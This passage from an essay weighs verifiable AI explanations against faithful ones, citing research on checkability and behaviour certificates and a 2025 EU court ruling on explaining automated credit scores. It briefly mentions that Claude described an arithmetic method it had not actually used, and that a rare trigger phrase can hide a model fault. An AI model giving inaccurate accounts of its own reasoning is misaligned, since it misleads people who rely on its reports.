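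One of the five involved mazes. Finding out whether a maze has a route to the exit can take a long search, but if the AI highlights a route, a person can quickly trace it. Fok and Weld compare the route to a certificate for a hard computational problem. (It works in one direction only, since a highlighted route that runs through a wall doesn't show that no route exists.) They also calculate that even a poor AI can help if its answers are easy to check. Suppose a person labels 80% of images correctly, and the AI only 10%, but the person can always tell when the AI is right. Taking the AI's label in those cases and working alone in the rest gives an accuracy of

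0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82%.

The same kind of explanation can help on one task and not on another. If a trusted article gives Einstein's birthplace as Ulm, highlighting that sentence settles where he was born. But highlighting a reviewer's praise for a film's special effects doesn't settle whether the review is positive, because the reviewer may go on to call the film terrible.

The split between the 24 results and the five is very clean, but the tasks may partly explain it. Trivia questions and mazes have answers that people can recognise once they see them, while many of the other tasks required predictions about people. A better test would keep the task the same and change only the explanation. Fok and Weld suggest a test in which the AI says which of three exits from a maze is nearest. They predict that showing the route to that exit would not help much, but that showing the shortest routes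 to all three would. Even then, the person would have to trust that each route was the shortest.

Fok and Weld consider faithfulness less important than verifiability for a single decision. Claude's account of carrying the 1 in 36 + 59 described a method it hadn't used, yet anyone who checked the steps could safely accept 95. A list of the weights in a large linear model would be faithful, but few people could use it to check a prediction. Explanations can also do harm. Several studies found that people trusted an AI more when it explained its answer, whether or not the answer was right.

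Information about how a model reached its answer sometimes helps. If a program diagnoses lung cancer from a CT scan and highlights something outside the lung, a doctor has good reason to set the diagnosis aside. But the patient may still have cancer, so the doctor has to start again from the scan. Fok and Weld think such obvious flaws are rare, since a model often reaches a wrong answer for a believable reason. They limit their argument to individual decisions and accept that faithful explanations may help developers find faults in a model.

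### Evidence about a model's behaviour

Someone who can't check an answer may still know a good deal about the model that gave it. *Trust in AI* (Shen, 2022) uses "behaviour certificate" for any evidence about how a model behaves, from its results on unfamiliar data to a proof that its design rules out certain outputs. The user first specifies what they are trusting the model to do and on what data, then uses the certificates to estimate how likely it is to succeed. Doctors already rely on electrocardiogram machines without knowing how they work. Patients with a new pacemaker check their own pulse at first and gradually come to trust the device.

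Shen concludes that being able to run a model at will is necessary and sufficient for trusting it, while being able to interpret it is neither. The examples support the claim that interpretation isn't necessary. Running the model may be enough to catch common faults, which show up in random tests, but not a rare trigger like the odd phrase in the loan applications. Shen acknowledges that interpretability can work with less data and can help when people can't specify in advance everything they want from a model.

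Konrad, Adam and colleagues (2026), in *The Open-Box Fallacy*, also reject the idea that people must understand a model's internals before using it in fields such as medicine and credit. A hospital doesn't need a theory of a surgeon's thought processes. It relies on exams, supervised practice, records of outcomes, liability and the power to withdraw a licence. Konrad and colleagues propose that a measure called verification coverage should appear next to a model's capability scores. It applies to one particular use of a model and records whether that use has

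- a defined domain,
- a way to check outputs,
- monitoring after release,
- a named party who is responsible,
- a way for affected people to get reasons and appeal, and
- set conditions for withdrawing the system.

If any of the six components is missing, the use should not go ahead, however good the rest are. Konrad and colleagues rate the existing arrangements in five fields, and every field gets a low rating on at least one component, so none would qualify if a low rating counted as missing. Medicine's weak point is monitoring. They cite a 2024 review that found prospective studies of performance after release for only 62 of 692 AI devices approved by the US Food and Drug Administration. Criminal justice rates low on four of the six components. The ratings are the researchers' own illustrative judgments, so they are better evidence of what the measure would reveal than of how safe each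 field is.

### Claims that have no cheap check

One objection to relying on verification is that many important claims can't be checked the way the highlighted route can. Nobody can check today whether a borrower will repay next year, and even the outcome may not settle whether the forecast was a good one. Fok and Weld imagine two loan applicants with identical data who get the same forecast, but one repays and the other defaults. For judgments of character, such as whether a job applicant is trustworthy, people may not even agree on what would make an answer correct.

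Proponents of verification mostly accept this. Zhang and colleagues exclude contested judgments from their guarantees, and Fok and Weld expect explanations to help little on such tasks. Konrad and colleagues would not let an AI act alone where nothing can check its outputs, but would let it advise a named person who is accountable for the decision. That gives the applicant someone to complain to. But the accountable person, like the people in most of Fok and Weld's 24 results, would still have a forecast they can't verify and an explanation that may only make them more confident in it.

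Knowing when the model tends to go wrong would help that person. Fok and Weld recommend following an AI when it is likely to do better than the person would, and judging that choice by what was likely beforehand rather than by how the case turns out. Experienced photographers let the camera set the exposure but override it in snow, because they know the camera gets it wrong there. This knowledge is a rough input–output explanation, and they don't need to understand the camera's circuits to have it. The person can also check the facts that went into a forecast, such as whether the applicant's recorded income is up to date.

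### A phone contract refused on a credit score

In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a customer, known in the case as CK, a contract costing 10 euros a month after an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated her as not creditworthy. The agency told CK that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight, but the information it sent her suggested that her credit was very good. It declined to disclose more, citing trade secrets. An Austrian court found in 2019 that the agency had broken EU data protection law, but Vienna's city council refused to enforce the decision. CK sued, and the Vienna court referred the case to the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU).

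EU law entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a fully automated decision significantly affects them. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU held that this is a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data to reach the result. The main purpose of the right is to let people give their view of the decision and contest it. The explanation must therefore be concise and easy to understand, and it must show them which of their data the system used.

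The phone company turned CK down, and the agency only supplied the assessment. But the law firm Arthur Cox notes that, under a 2023 ruling by the same court, a credit score itself counts as an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer a contract.

### What a person needs in order to contest a decision

A passed check would not meet this standard. Suppose an auditor certified that the agency's scores are 90% accurate, or proved that a computer had calculated CK's score exactly as a secret formula requires. Both certificates could be sound, but CK could not learn from either one which of her data had counted against her. Konrad and colleagues describe a similar gap in a New York City law that requires a bias audit before an employer uses an automated hiring tool. Such an audit can report differences between groups without giving a rejected applicant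 any way to challenge the tool's part in the decision.

A full description of the internals would not meet the standard either. The CJEU held that neither a complex formula on its own nor a detailed account of every step is concise and intelligible enough. By the same reasoning, a list of a network's parameters or an attribution graph with hundreds of nodes would fail, even if it were perfectly faithful to the model.

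For credit scores, the Court suggested it could be enough to tell people how far a change in their data would have changed the result. Suppose an applicant needs 60 points and CK has 52, made up of 20 for her age, 22 for her payment record and 10 for her address. An address in another district would have earned 20 points and brought her total to 62. If the agency tells her this, she can point out that she has moved, or argue that her address shouldn't count at all. This input–output explanation answers the kind of "what if" question Woodward has in mind. It may be incomplete, since a mistake in her payment record could also have kept her from getting the contract.

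Faithfulness matters more to someone contesting an answer than to someone deciding whether to accept one. The organiser can rely on a checked schedule even if the model's account of how it made the schedule is wrong. But if the agency blamed CK's payment record when her address had made the difference, she would waste her effort disputing the payment record. The Court required the explanation to cover what the agency actually did. If the real assessment differed from the result the agency gave CK, the agency must explain the difference.

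CK can't confirm an explanation by herself, so a check would be useful. An expert appointed by the Vienna court had proposed giving her the formula, the value the agency assigned to her for each factor, and a list of scores calculated by the same rule over a year, so that she could test the agency's account. When trade secrets or other people's data are involved, the CJEU requires the company to show them to a regulator or court, which decides case by case how much the person may see. Austria may not have a general rule refusing access whenever a trade secret is involved. A regulator with access to the scoring program could enter the new address and see whether the total rises to 62. That would be an output-level check of the explanation, though nobody can check the forecast itself.

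The ruling covers only decisions based solely on automated processing. If a bank employee actually weighs an AI's advice before deciding, as Konrad and colleagues recommend for claims that nobody can check, the applicant may not have this right. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a separate right to an explanation when a decision that significantly affects them is based on the output of certain high-risk systems, including some used for credit. In July 2026, an amending law postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. Because Article 86 applies only to high-risk systems, it is uncertain whether people can use it before those dates.
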